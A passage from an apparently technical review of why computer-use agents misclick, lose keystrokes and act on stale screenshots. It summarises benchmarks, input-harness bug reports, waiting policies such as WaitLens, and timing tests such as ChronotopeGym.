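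Zooming out lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues saw some clicks land where the target had been before the zoom, and they conclude that the models memorize positions at a fixed scale. But zooming to 70% also cuts a target's area by about half, so ordinary imprecision could explain some of the drop. A test with the same zoom and enlarged targets would separate the two explanations.

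Restyling the page barely changed the average scores, but about 15% of predictions switched between hit and miss. Of these, 378 went from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit. An agent that reliably clicks a button could start missing it after a redesign, even if the model's benchmark score barely changes.

The researchers also tried to reduce the weakness by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages. None of the training mixtures helped on average, and going from 6,500 examples to 25,000 made the results worse. They adjusted only about 0.04% of the model's parameters, so this is weak evidence against heavier training.

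Jahin and Parvez examined relational instructions more closely with GUI-Primitives, which has 994 items arranged in pairs. The two items in a pair share a screenshot and a landmark but differ in the relation, which changes the correct target. The pairs cover seven relations: left or right, above or below, inside or outside, same row or column, nearest or farthest, position in a list, and visible or hidden. A model that always clicks the most prominent element can get at most one item in each pair right.

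The best of the 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, hit the target on 31% of items. People chose the correct element 96.9% of the time on a checked subset, but their task was easier because they only had to choose between two marked boxes, while the models had to find a point on the whole screen.

That difference explains most of the models' failures. Depending on the relation, 60% to 92% of all predictions landed on neither of the two elements. Those that did land on one of them were on the right one 82% to 90% of the time for left or right, above or below, distance and list position. On the checked subset, Claude Opus 4.7 landed on one of the two elements in 62 of 185 items and chose correctly in 60 of them, which is about as accurate as the people were. The choice looked close to chance only for "inside or outside" and "visible or hidden", and those items all came from artificial screenshots.

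Jahin and Parvez also report a result that points the other way, which they take as a sign that the relation word confuses the models. If a model hits a share *a* of the items, and its results within a pair are independent, it should get both items right in about *a*² of the pairs. The models did worse than this, but a preference for one side of the screen would have the same effect. A model that hits 30% of left-hand targets and 10% of right-hand ones would get both items right in 3% of pairs, not the 4% predicted from its 20% average. The researchers found such a preference, with clicks 2.7 times as likely to land on one of the two elements when the target was the left one, so the count of where clicks landed is the better guide.

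An test with numbered marks drawn on the two elements supports the same reading. With the marks, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, since it no longer had to search. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose by only 9 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Clicking the landmark itself was a common error, accounting for 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures on the relations tested and 21% of GPT-5's. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model clicked the label "First Name" instead of the field below it. On many web pages, clicking a label puts the cursor in its field, so Yuan and colleagues' test might have counted that click as correct.

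Real screenshots were much harder than artificial ones. On the real ones, 96% of predictions landed on neither element, and several models hit no targets. The typical target covered 0.05% of the screenshot, or a square about 32 pixels wide on a 1920-by-1080 screen. A leftover scaling error may have contributed to the scores of zero, which are suspiciously low for models that can find named controls.

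### Inside a model that clicks too low

A benchmark can show that a model output the wrong point, but not whether the model ever represented the right one internally. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, investigates this question by examining the internals of UI-TARS 1.5.

The task was deliberately simple: the model was told to click on a coloured square on a plain grey background. Each picture was 476 pixels square. Models of this type divide a picture into small tiles called patches before processing it, and these pictures divided into a 17 by 17 grid of patches, each 28 pixels wide. The coloured square filled exactly one patch. Five colours and 289 possible positions gave 1,445 pictures.

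UI-TARS did badly. Its clicks landed as follows:

| Where the click landed | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the square | 413 | 28.6% |
| One patch too low | 837 | 57.9% |
| Two patches too low | 76 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 119 | 8.2% |

The paper's summary gives a misclick rate of about 50%, but these counts give 71%. More than a quarter of the clicks hit the square, which counts against a wrong top edge in the harness, because that error would have shifted every click equally.

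Neo and colleagues then examined the model in three steps, starting with its confidence. A language model processes its input through a series of layers and writes a coordinate one digit at a time. The researchers converted the model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next digit, which let them track how the prediction developed. The probability of the chosen digit jumped in the last two layers even when the digit was wrong, so the model's confidence could not be used to detect misclicks.

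Next, they used activation patching to look for where the model settles on a coordinate. Their two test pictures showed a blue square at (154, 154) and at (238, 238), so the correct first digit was 1 for the first picture and 2 for the second. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced one piece of its internal state with the corresponding piece from the second and measured how far the answer shifted from 1 towards 2. They repeated this for each layer and text position. The replacement had a strong effect in layers 21 to 25, at a marker that the model writes just before the coordinates. In the last two layers, the effect was strongest at the opening bracket, right before the first digit. This suggests that the model assembles the location at the marker and reads it out at the bracket.

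Finally, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a piece of information from the model's internal state. Around layer 14, a probe could recover the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels, close enough to identify the right patch, whose edges are 14 pixels from its centre. Probes for the coordinates the model would later give were less accurate, with an error of 16 to 20 pixels. In the late layers, another probe could predict with 80% balanced accuracy whether the model was about to click one patch too low (guessing would give 50%).

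Neo and colleagues conclude that the model represents the correct location in its middle layers and then loses it before it answers. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't prove it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is to be expected in a picture with a single square, but not that the model uses it to choose its click. The patching result comes from one pair of pictures and concerns only the first digit.

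The comparison between the probes is also weaker evidence than it looks. A probe that recovered the square's true position perfectly and always predicted a click one patch below it would be off by 28 pixels whenever the click hit the square or landed two patches too low. Averaged over all the pictures, that is an error of more than 9 pixels. So a good part of the 16-to-20-pixel error could come from variation in how far the model misses.

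The error rate does not carry over to real screens. The same model hit 91% of named controls on Wang and colleagues' unchanged web pages, which would be impossible if most of its clicks fell 28 pixels too low on controls of ordinary height. A blank picture with one square is unlike anything the model normally sees. The researchers suggest that training on real interfaces may have taught it to expect clickable things below eye-catching ones, but they did not test this. The type of failure, in which a model locates the target but gives the wrong coordinates, might still generalise. Wang and colleagues give examples of something similar on real pages, where a model names the correct element in its reasoning but gives coordinates that point elsewhere, though they do not count how many times this happened.

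### Zooming in before the click

If small targets cause misses, one remedy is to crop the screenshot, enlarge the crop and have the model choose a point again. The harness then converts that point back to full-screen coordinates, which adds another step where a scaling error can occur.

Li and colleagues trained a model to output both a click and a box around the predicted target. If the box is small relative to the screenshot, the software crops the screenshot around the click and the model tries again, up to two times. Large targets need no crop, which saves time and keeps their surroundings in view. The model scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 16.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model of the same size without this training. That gain combines the effects of cropping and training. The method can fail when a click is far from the target, because the next crop is centred on that click and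 may not contain the target.

Zhang and colleagues' ReClick, published in October 2026, tries to avoid this by checking several parts of the screenshot. The model first predicts a click point from the full screenshot. The software then makes three enlarged crops, one around that point and two from other regions chosen using the model's attention scores. The model predicts a new point in each crop, which brings the total to four candidates. The software scores each candidate by how likely the model finds it in the other views and how close it is to the other candidates, then chooses the one with the highest total.

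Adding ReClick to the ConClick-trained model raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 66.0% to 72.4%. Fewer clicks on wrong elements accounted for 4.4 points of that 6.3-point gain, so ReClick's zooming reduced these errors more than the ConClick training had. On two benchmarks where the model already scored higher, ReClick added only 1.0 and 1.6 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from zooming in on regions other than the one around the first click. When the researchers removed the two crops of other regions, the score fell to 66.3%, almost the same as without zooming. This fits the finding that many wrong clicks are on the wrong control, since zooming in on the wrong control doesn't bring the right one into view. Removing the crops also left fewer candidates to choose from, which may account for part of the drop.

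Zooming can also cause errors by hiding context. ZoomClick, an earlier method that narrows the view step by step, slightly raised the same model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro but lowered its score on OSWorld-G from 70.2% to 65.9%. ReClick also adds delay because it processes up to four images per click, and on a live screen the target may move or disappear while the model is comparing them.

### After the model has named a point

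A fixed screenshot can't test that last risk, because nothing on it moves. It also can't test whether a click reaches its target. The benchmark scores the model's coordinates directly, so a correctly aimed click counts as a hit even if the operating system would have blocked it or another window would have caught it.

Yuan and colleagues' execution test comes closest to real use, since a browser receives each click and the page responds. But the researchers designed it to remove the problems of a live session. The page is already loaded when the click arrives, the program waits 0.25 to 1.75 seconds for a response, and it reloads the page after any click that had an effect. The researchers also exclude parts of the page that change on their own, such as clocks.

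The model also gets only one attempt. Several of these studies made the models give their most probable answer every time, so asking again with the same screenshot would normally produce the same point. An agent in a real task gets more information, because clicking the wrong control often opens a menu or page it did not intend to open. A single-click score does not measure the agent's ability to recognize the mistake from this instead of just clicking again.

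## Tests of input software: keystrokes lost or changed

To type "café", a harness must turn each letter into a key press, the operating system and the program must turn the key presses back into letters, and the right text field must have keyboard focus. Any of these can fail, and some failures leave text on the screen that looks almost right.

### From text to key presses and back

A keyboard sends key codes, which are numbers that identify physical keys. A keyboard map turns each code into a character, depending on which modifier keys, such as Shift, are down. On a typical Linux machine, code 10 is "1", code 19 is "0" and code 36 is Enter.

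To simulate typing, the harness looks up which key and modifiers produce a character in a keyboard map, then sends those. If the receiving program uses a different map, the text changes. lmingari's *Incorrect characters inserted on web browser* describes a case with wtype, a typing tool for Linux desktops that use the Wayland display system. "Hello" arrived correctly in a terminal but as "1223" in a browser.

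The bug report gives no cause, but a simple explanation that fits could be that wtype numbers letters in order of first appearance, starting from code 9, and the browser ignores wtype's map and uses the standard one. wtype would then send "Hello" as codes 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, which the browser would read as Escape, 1, 2, 2, 3. The fourteenth different character in a text would arrive as code 22, which is Backspace, and delete the character before it.

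Some characters have no key on the map. *Chromium doesn't accept some characters* (emersion, 2021) reports that the Chromium browser accepted a frog emoji from wtype but not "é", "α" or "#". The maintainer of wtype found that running the command twice typed a single "α" in the address bar.

Modifier keys that stay down too long can garble typed text and trigger unintended shortcuts. In *[xdotool] Gibberish Typing + Multiple HotKeys Executions on keyboard shortcut key assigning*, an Arch Linux user reported setting the shortcut Windows key + Y to type a web address. It typed gibberish instead and triggered other shortcuts, including those for opening Firefox and locking the screen. The Windows key was probably still down when the typing began, since a delay before typing helped.

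### A systematic test of the input path

Aggarwal and colleagues built CUA-AutoDebug to test input software more systematically than bug reports, which show one fault at a time. It is meant to distinguish wrong actions by the model from correct actions that the software carries out wrongly. A small desktop application records the keyboard and mouse input it receives, and the test compares this record with the input requested. The test also checks the effect of the input, such as whether a drag moved the object. For shortcuts that the operating system handles itself, the test records the events before they would reach the application.

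The catalogue has 100 cases, covering clicks, drags, scrolls, single keys, key combinations, typed text and sequences of these. The interface under test didn't support six of them. The researchers ran the other 94 five times each through SSH, a remote command connection, and PyAutoGUI, a Python library for simulated input. Of these, 83 passed and 11 failed. The failures included the following:

| Input requested | Input received | Cause |
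|---|---|---|
| < | > | Wrong combination of key and modifier |
| Accented text | Text without the accented characters | No entry for them in the keyboard map |
| The name of a shell variable | The path stored in the variable | A command shell interpreted the text |
| Keypad Enter or Menu | No such key press | No translation for the key's name |
| Caps Lock, then letters | Lowercase letters | The software silently skipped Caps Lock |

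All 11 failures involved the keyboard. Five concerned characters such as accented letters, four concerned named keys, and the other two were the reversed bracket and the shell variable. Every click, drag and scroll in the catalogue passed this first stage.

The reversed bracket probably comes from an extra key that many keyboard maps include. That key types "<" alone and ">" with Shift, whereas on a US keyboard "<" is Shift plus comma. Software that picks the extra key but still adds Shift would type ">" instead of "<".

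The shell fault happened because the harness put the text inside a shell command. If an agent meant to type `$HOME`, the shell would replace it with something like `/home/user` before any typing began. Shells can also run commands embedded in text, so a harness with this flaw might execute part of the text it was meant to type, though the researchers don't report this.

The researchers fixed these faults by sending the text exactly as written, mapping key names and modifiers explicitly, and adding support for characters missing from the default map. All 94 cases then passed all five runs.

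The catalogue counts each case once, however often an agent would need it, so 11 failures in 94 cases is not an error rate. An agent writing English emails might never encounter any of these faults, while one writing code would type "<" and "$" constantly. The test is also better at finding faults that occur every time than occasional ones. A case that failed once in 100 runs would pass all five repetitions about 95% of the time.

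The second stage tested harnesses written for particular models. The researchers gave a model a short instruction, such as clicking a coloured square, and compared its reply with the action the harness executed and the input that arrived. In these examples the model's action was correct:

| Harness | Model's action | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Scroll down five wheel clicks | Scrolled up 600 |
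| Gemini | Press F5 or Page Down | Typed the key's name as text |
| Qwen3.5 | Middle-click | Nothing |
| Qwen3.5 | Ctrl-click | Released Ctrl, then clicked |
| Qwen3.5 | Move, then scroll or drag | Carried out only the first action |

In the scrolling fault, the harness reversed the direction and treated a distance in pixels as a number of wheel clicks. It failed all six repetitions of the direction test before the researchers corrected it and passed all six afterwards. The Ctrl-click fault would be harder to spot. In a file manager, Ctrl-click normally adds a file to the selection, but a plain click selects only that file, so an agent collecting ten files to move would move only one.

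The comparison also revealed a mistake by a model, which described a triple-click but issued a double-click. In many text editors, a double-click selects a word instead of a line or paragraph, so whatever the agent types next replaces too little text. Aggarwal and colleagues give examples from this stage but no totals, so it isn't clear which kind of mistake is more common.

### Input methods and focus

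An input-method editor is a program that builds characters from several key presses. To write Chinese, for example, a user can type the sound of a word in Pinyin, a system for spelling Chinese in Latin letters, and choose from the characters the editor offers.

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a benchmark of 181 tasks on Windows, reports errors when PyAutoGUI types while a Chinese input method editor is active. In a task to write a Python file, some of the code came out in Chinese because the editor treated the letters as Pinyin. According to the paper, this conflict also caused unintended shortcuts and failures to open files.

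They describe the intercepted characters as non-ASCII (outside the basic Latin set). Their example suggests a wider problem, because Python code is mostly basic Latin letters, and a Pinyin editor takes those as input. A harness could pass every test on an English-language machine and still fail to type ordinary English text on one with a Pinyin editor. Switching the editor to its English mode before typing should prevent this, if the agent notices which mode is active.

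Li and colleagues don't count these failures. They report that Gemini 3 Flash completed 17.1% of tasks with Chinese instructions and 20.0% with English ones, and they attribute the difference to comprehension. If the Chinese instructions also led the agent to type more Chinese text, input faults could explain part of the difference.

Correct characters can still go to the wrong place, or nowhere, if the intended field doesn't have focus. In *A3* (Android Agent Arena), Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models and agents on 201 tasks in 20 phone apps and saw many cases of typing before a field was selected. One agent, told to search for "Linear Algebra" on the online course site Coursera, got the first two steps right but then started typing without tapping the search bar, and after that it only typed and waited.

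Chai and colleagues suspect that the training data causes these errors. The people who recorded example tasks sometimes tapped a field before typing, and sometimes didn't because the app had already selected it. A model trained on both has to learn to look for signs of focus, such as a cursor or an open on-screen keyboard, which it can't learn from the recorded actions alone. The researchers don't give a count of these errors either, and they tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current agents may make them less often.

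WindowsWorld describes a desktop case that could do more harm than the phone case, where the stray text had no effect. An agent copied data from Excel to paste into Word, but the switch to Word failed, and the agent pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. This may have overwritten some of the cells the agent was copying from.

### Characters lost when typing is too fast

Key presses wait in an event queue until a program handles them. People rarely type fast enough for this to matter, but software can type that fast. Firefox on Linux lost zeros from scanned barcodes, according to a bug report that is still open (coding, in *[GTK] Firefox is missing characters in fast-typing applications*). A barcode reader acts as a very fast keyboard, so the reporter imitated one with a script that typed ten zeros and then "1234567890", 30 times.

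Most of the rows of zeros reached Firefox with only seven to nine zeros, a loss of roughly one in ten. Every "1234567890" row arrived complete, and the text editor gedit received everything. When Firefox dropped a character for another user, that user's log showed all the key presses and releases in the right order, so the character was lost after the keyboard had sent it.

The developers never settled on a cause. One of them suspected that Firefox mistook fast repeats for a key held down and skipped some to keep up. That would explain the zeros, but a barcode containing "434" sometimes lost its second 4, even though a 3 separates the two 4s. The handling of input methods is a better candidate, because the losses stopped when that user switched to a simpler input method. They also stopped with a setting that changes how Firefox receives input events.

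Keystrokes can also be lost or changed over remote connections. VNC is a system for operating a distant or virtual computer by sending it keystrokes and receiving its screen. Gao (2018), in *typing string via VNC is unreliable*, a bug report about the virtual-machine software QEMU, describes characters that arrived twice, out of order or not at all, and text that was cut off before the end.

The closest case to a computer-use agent is openQA, which tests operating systems by sending keystrokes and checking the screen. According to *test fails in window_system because "typing string is too fast in wayland"*, text typed into the GNOME desktop had missing or repeated characters, and the failures disappeared if testers restarted the job a few times. The proposed fix was to lower the typing speed from 50 keys a second to 10. A delayed key release could plausibly explain the repeated characters.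 On Wayland, a program produces the repeats itself while a key is down, so it may type the letter again if a busy desktop passes on the release too late.

Delays between keys are a common remedy. Zebra's *adding a keystring delay*, a manual page for its barcode-scanning products, recommends one for remote applications that can't receive data as fast as it arrives. The password manager KeePass added one to its Linux typing plugin. In *Script is Consistently Dropping Random Characters*, a discussion about the automation tool AutoKey, one user settled on a delay of 50 milliseconds.

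Delays add up in long texts. The table below adds Gym-Anything and the researchers' own fast harness, both from Aggarwal and colleagues' speed experiments. The fast harness types 100 characters in about 15 milliseconds.

| Typing method | Time per character | Time for 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fast harness | about 0.15 ms | 0.15 seconds |
| Gym-Anything | 6 ms | 6 seconds |
| openQA, default | 20 ms | 20 seconds |
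| AutoKey user | 50 ms | 50 seconds |
| openQA, slowed down | 100 ms | 100 seconds |

The figures for Gym-Anything and AutoKey count only the added delay. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report whether text always arrived intact at the highest speed. But the fast harness barely changed one model's benchmark score, which suggests serious losses were rare on those tasks. The programs in the bug reports needed far more time, so no single delay suits every program.

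No published study seems to have measured how often running agents lose characters, and a rate can't be calculated from bug reports. As with clicks, even a low error rate adds up over a long text. Gao reports characters out of order more often than once in a few hundred keystrokes. If one keystroke in 300 went wrong independently of the others, a 20-character password would be entered correctly about 94% of the time, but a 1,000-character document less than 4% of the time. Real losses are less evenly spread. The Firefox test, for example, lost only zeros.

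### Pasting instead of typing

A harness can avoid most of these faults by putting the text on the clipboard and sending the paste shortcut. The text then doesn't pass through the keyboard map or the input-method editor, and only the shortcut's keystrokes have to arrive, however long the text is. Another AutoKey user switched to this method, with a 0.1-second pause between filling the clipboard and pasting. Without the pause, a program might paste the clipboard's old contents.

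Pasting still depends on focus, as the spreadsheet case shows, and some programs don't allow it. *Paste text on VNC terminal that don't allow copy-paste* is a short script that instead types out the clipboard's contents, with 100 milliseconds between keys. The paste shortcut also differs between programs, and in Linux terminals Ctrl+V often does something other than paste. When the harness pastes text, it overwrites the clipboard, so the agent loses any data it was using the clipboard to carry between programs. Some web pages react to individual key presses, for example to show search suggestions, and may not respond to pasted text.

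When a paste fails, usually the whole text is missing, which is easier to notice than one lost letter.

### What a screenshot shows of a typing fault

The typing tool's log is little help in finding lost keystrokes. In *XType abcd produces ad*, a user of the automation tool UI.Vision lost two letters out of four in a virtual machine while the tool's log looked normal. In *Cannot type via Remote Desktop Windows using RF + Sikuli X*, Vu describes a log that recorded a message as typed when nothing had arrived. An agent therefore has to check the screenshot for typing faults, as it does for missed clicks.

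Some of these errors are obvious, such as an empty search bar, Chinese characters in a Python file or "1223" in place of "Hello". Others leave text that is wrong but plausible. If a program should reorder stock when fewer than 10 items remain, a ">" in place of "<" makes it reorder when more than 10 remain, and the code still runs. A price of 1000 that loses a zero is still a valid price. An expanded shell variable gives a path that works on the agent's computer but may fail on any other. To catch these errors, the model has to compare the text character by character with what it meant to type, perhaps in a screenshot too small to show the difference clearly.

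Errors are harder to see in password fields, where the row of dots may reveal a missing character but not a changed one. In *Keyboard Maestro (KM) is changing case of text over VNC*, a user found that simulated typing altered the capitals in a password. Pasting failed too, possibly because the field didn't allow it, so the user displayed the password in a window and typed it by hand.

When keystrokes are lost or changed, the first visible sign may be an error message that points to the wrong cause. One Firefox user had a security key that typed one-time login codes, and about half of the codes lost at least one character. The website showed the error "invalid two-factor code", which suggested that the key was faulty. An agent that believed the message might request new codes and type each one too fast.

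A screenshot can also miss an error because the affected text is outside the visible area. UmaMaheshwarRao, in *screen type some times misses the characters*, saw an address lose its first two letters, so that "https:" became "tps:". If a long address has scrolled to its end in a narrow field, the screenshot shows only the correct part and not the damaged beginning.

Li and colleagues used a model to judge from screenshots whether agents had reached 518 intermediate goals. Its judgements closely matched those of two people, but it sometimes counted an action as successful when another window hid the true state, and sometimes missed a success because the agent had since minimised or switched windows. An agent checking its own typing from screenshots can make the same mistakes.

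Copying the text back out of the field allows an exact comparison with what was typed, but password fields usually prevent copying. Some tools also report whether input was verified.

Retyping the text helps with some faults but not others. In the Firefox report, a librarian whose scan had lost a digit scanned the book again at once and got the right number. But a missing entry in a keyboard map drops the same character on every attempt. If the agent clears the field, retypes the text and sees the same error, it should switch to pasting or another input method.

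## Timing experiments: slow screens and late clicks

A correct keystroke can still arrive too fast for the program, and clicks have timing problems too. The harness may take a screenshot before the program has responded to the last click, or the model may take so long to choose the next click that the screen has changed by the time the click arrives. Waiting longer after each action helps with the first problem and acting sooner helps with the second, so fixing one can make the other worse. For example, a long pause after every click gives a slow page time to load, but a notification may appear and vanish during the pause.

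### When the screenshot comes back almost at once

Ordinary harnesses take roughly 2 to 3 seconds to return a screenshot after an action. Aggarwal and colleagues timed the parts of that delay in two harnesses and found that most of it was a deliberate two-second pause after every action. Their own fast harness omits the pause, keeps the current screen in memory, prepares images in the background, and returns the screenshot in the same exchange that carried the action. This cut the delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, and most of the 28 is the time the harness holds the mouse button down.

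They then ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, on the same 50 OSWorld tasks five times with an ordinary harness and five times with the fast one. The agent took longer with the fast harness.

| Mean per task | Ordinary harness | Fast harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls and the agent's own code | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
| Waits the agent asked for | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Other time spent on input and screenshots | 12.7 s | 0.3 s |
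| Total time | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Steps (each may hold several actions) | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Score | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The fast harness saved about 12 seconds per task, but the agent spent nearly 22 more seconds on extra steps and waits. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the extra steps to screenshots taken before the program had updated. In the Save As run described earlier, the agent took 5.8 seconds to request a second screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a wait of about 100 milliseconds would have been enough.

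The table allows a rough estimate of how much time an early screenshot wastes. The agent took 2.3 more steps and spent 18.2 more seconds on model calls and its own code, or nearly 8 seconds per extra step. Dropping the fixed pause saved only about 2 seconds per step, so a pause can save time overall if it prevents an extra step about a quarter of the time. The estimate is rough because it attributes all of the added time to the added steps, and because Aggarwal and colleagues don't count how many of those steps followed an early screenshot.

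The scores differed by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in both modes. Results on individual tasks were slightly less consistent with the fast harness, where the agent got the same score in all five runs on 45 of the 50 tasks, compared with 48 with the ordinary harness. GPT-6 Astra apparently made up for the early screenshots by taking more of them, and its runs took longer and cost more. The mean cost per task rose from $0.53 to $0.91 even though the model wrote fewer tokens, probably because each extra step sends another screenshot.

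This result comes from one strong model at one setting, and a weaker model might have clicked the menu again instead of waiting. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of training on desktops that respond at different speeds. If so, training could change it. A simpler test would be to put a pause of a tenth or a fifth of a second back into the fast harness, which would add about a second per task and might remove most of the extra steps.

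### Fixed waits and adaptive waits

A wait of a tenth of a second is too short on a cheap phone with a poor connection. *WAITLENS* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that test the phone apps of Meituan, a large Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. Meituan's agents wait 20 seconds after every action.

The researchers first looked at 468 clicks on four low-end phones with slow connections. For each click, two people marked when the screen showed enough of the response for the agent to decide what to do next. The median time to that point was 6.97 seconds, and five clicks took longer than the full 20-second wait. About 98 of the 156 minutes of waiting came after the screen was already usable.

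WaitLens replaces the fixed wait with a small vision-language model that judges whether the screen is ready. Every quarter of a second, WaitLens takes a screenshot and gives the model the screen before the click, a strip of up to four recent screenshots, and the current one. The strip matters because a half-loaded page can look finished until more of it appears. The agent gets the latest screenshot after two "ready" verdicts in a row, or after 20 seconds if that doesn't happen.

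Such a model can learn to treat a short strip of screenshots as a sign that the page isn't ready, regardless of what the page shows. This is because screenshots taken soon after a click have few earlier ones to go with them and usually show unfinished pages. Ikeura and colleagues added training examples in which the length of the strip was unrelated to the time since the click. This lowered the share of unready screens that the model called ready from 29.5% to 24.6%.

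To compare waiting policies, they replayed recordings of 3,868 interactions and noted when each policy would have returned its screenshot.

| Policy | Screenshots taken too early | Mean wait | Mean wait after the screen was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 s | 71.8% | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Fixed, 2 s | 23.6% | 2.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Fixed, 3 s | 13.2% | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Fixed, 5 s | 8.0% | 5.0 s | 3.3 s |
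| Fixed, 10 s | 2.3% | 10.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Fixed, 20 s | 0.1% | 20.0 s | 18.0 s |
| WaitLens | 15.6% | 2.2 s | 0.9 s |

The headline result is that WaitLens cuts needless waiting by 95% compared with the 20-second wait. A fixed wait of 3 seconds cuts it by 92% and returns slightly fewer early screenshots than WaitLens. The advantage of WaitLens over a well-chosen fixed wait is about three quarters of a second saved per action.

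A developer who doesn't know whether the agent will run on fast or slow phones can't choose one fixed wait that suits both. In these recordings, which come from Meituan's daily testing, screens were ready after about 2 seconds on average. On the slow phones in the first sample, the average was over 7 seconds, and a 3-second wait would have been too short for more than half of the clicks. This is a good argument for adapting the wait, but the replay pools the results from all its phones, so it doesn't show how often WaitLens was early on the slow ones.

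Whether a 15.6% rate of early screenshots is acceptable depends on how much delay each one adds. If the agent only has to look again, which takes about 8 seconds by the estimate above, the average delay per action, including the wait and any second look, is about 3.5 seconds for WaitLens, 3.9 for the 2-second wait and 4.1 for the 3-second wait. These figures are rough because the 8-second estimate comes from a different agent on a desktop. WaitLens remains the best option until an early screenshot adds about 31 seconds on average. Beyond that the 3-second wait is better, and as the added delay grows further, longer waits become better still. An agent that orders the wrong meal because it misread a half-loaded page loses much more than 31 seconds.

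Some of the early screenshots would be hard for anyone to recognize as incomplete. One page showed the merchant's name but not yet the list of packages or the purchase buttons, and the blank area looked intentional. Another page seemed complete, but then the price of a voucher changed. An agent checking that price would have reported the old one. Ikeura and colleagues suggest telling the model what the last action was and what the test is for, so that it can predict what should appear on the screen.

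That suggestion may also explain an apparent conflict with the Save As run. In the WaitLens test, Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger general model, called 75% of unready screens ready, which would make it a poor judge of when to continue. But it was given only the screenshots, not the action or the goal, so it had to judge whether a page had finished loading. That is harder than checking for one particular thing, as GPT-6 Astra could do when it had just asked for a Save As dialog and could see that there wasn't one.

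Because the recordings are fixed, the replay can't show what an agent would have done with an early screenshot, or whether it would still have finished its task. Ikeura and colleagues say this needs a test with running agents. Some of the fault-injection experiments in the next section come closer to such a test, since they delay a phone's response while an agent is using it.

### A correct click for a screen that has gone

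In the opposite problem, the screenshot is good, but a correct response becomes wrong while the agent is thinking. Chen and Wang built a set of tests called ChronotopeGym to find out where this happens. They record the time of each of the four events described earlier, from the screen changing to the program receiving the action.

They separate these because runs with the same delay can fail for different reasons. In two of their runs, an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, and both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the screenshot the agent relied on. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the decision was final but before the click arrived, so faster delivery would have helped. In the second, it disappeared before the decision was final, but the newest available screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent view of the screen.

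ChronotopeGym has five tasks, and each changes something different while the agent works. A notification disappears, a balloon drifts, a login code expires, a banner pushes a button down the page, or a trading signal flips from buy to sell. Chen and Wang ran the tasks under three conditions:

- *Paused*: the task stands still until the agent acts.
- *Replay*: the agent sees the screen change just as it would in a live session, but an action that was right for the first screen still counts.
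- *Live*: the screen changes, and the action must be right when the program receives it.

If an agent did worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing pictures themselves would be confusing it. The agent sees the same pictures at the same times in Replay and Live, so a drop from Replay to Live measures how much performance suffers because the task moves on.

An agent that uses one model to plan and another to locate targets succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, clicked the notification every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, because it needed 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted 4. It also fell from 100% to zero on the balloon and trading tasks, even though it met the deadline in both. In the balloon task, the balloon had moved away by the time the click arrived.

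These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because they depend on how fast the researchers made the screen change. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, Agent S3, an established agent framework, succeeded in 88% of trials when it had 16 seconds to respond and in none when it had 8. Chen and Wang also tested an agent on a task only after it had passed the Paused version. That is the right way to isolate timing, but it means the high Paused scores are partly a result of selection.

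### How far a target moves while the model thinks

For a target moving at a steady speed, the size of the miss is simple to work out:

*displacement* = *speed* × *delay*

A balloon drifting at 16 pixels a second moves about 85 pixels in 5.3 seconds, so even a model with perfect aim would miss by that distance. Chen and Wang measured the 5.3 seconds on the notification task, but the balloon task seems to have taken about as long, since their example click misses by 84 pixels.

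The agent's original click hit the balloon in every trial at 2 pixels a second and missed in every trial at 4. In 5.3 seconds, the balloon moves about 11 pixels at the lower speed and 21 at the higher, so the click starts to miss at a displacement somewhere between the two. At 16 pixels a second, the balloon moves that far in about 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, so even a model five times faster, responding in about 1.1 seconds, might miss without any correction.

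Few things on an office worker's screen drift like balloons. More often, a page jumps once, when an advert loads or a banner appears, and then stays still. The speed of the movement hardly matters in that case. A click hits its target if it arrives before the jump and misses if it arrives after, provided that the jump is bigger than the target.

### Keep the click, start again, or update it

When the harness detects a screen change while the model is still generating its response, it can carry out the original click, discard it and query the model again with a new screenshot, or keep the decision and correct only the coordinates. Chen and Wang compared all three options with Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives successful trials out of 100.

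| What changed | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |
| Named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 99 |

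Surprisingly, in the second row, a click that was certain to hit became certain to miss when the model was asked to look again. Restarting added up to 6.1 seconds, and the balloon kept moving during the second attempt too. A restart gives the model a newer screenshot to start from, but accuracy depends on how old that screenshot is when the click lands. If the screen changes once and then stays still, the new answer remains correct, and restarting works almost every time.

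Restarting the model may have looked harmless at 1 pixel a second only because no restarts occurred. The harness restarted the model once the balloon had moved 6 pixels, which takes 6 seconds at that speed, and the agent had probably clicked by then.

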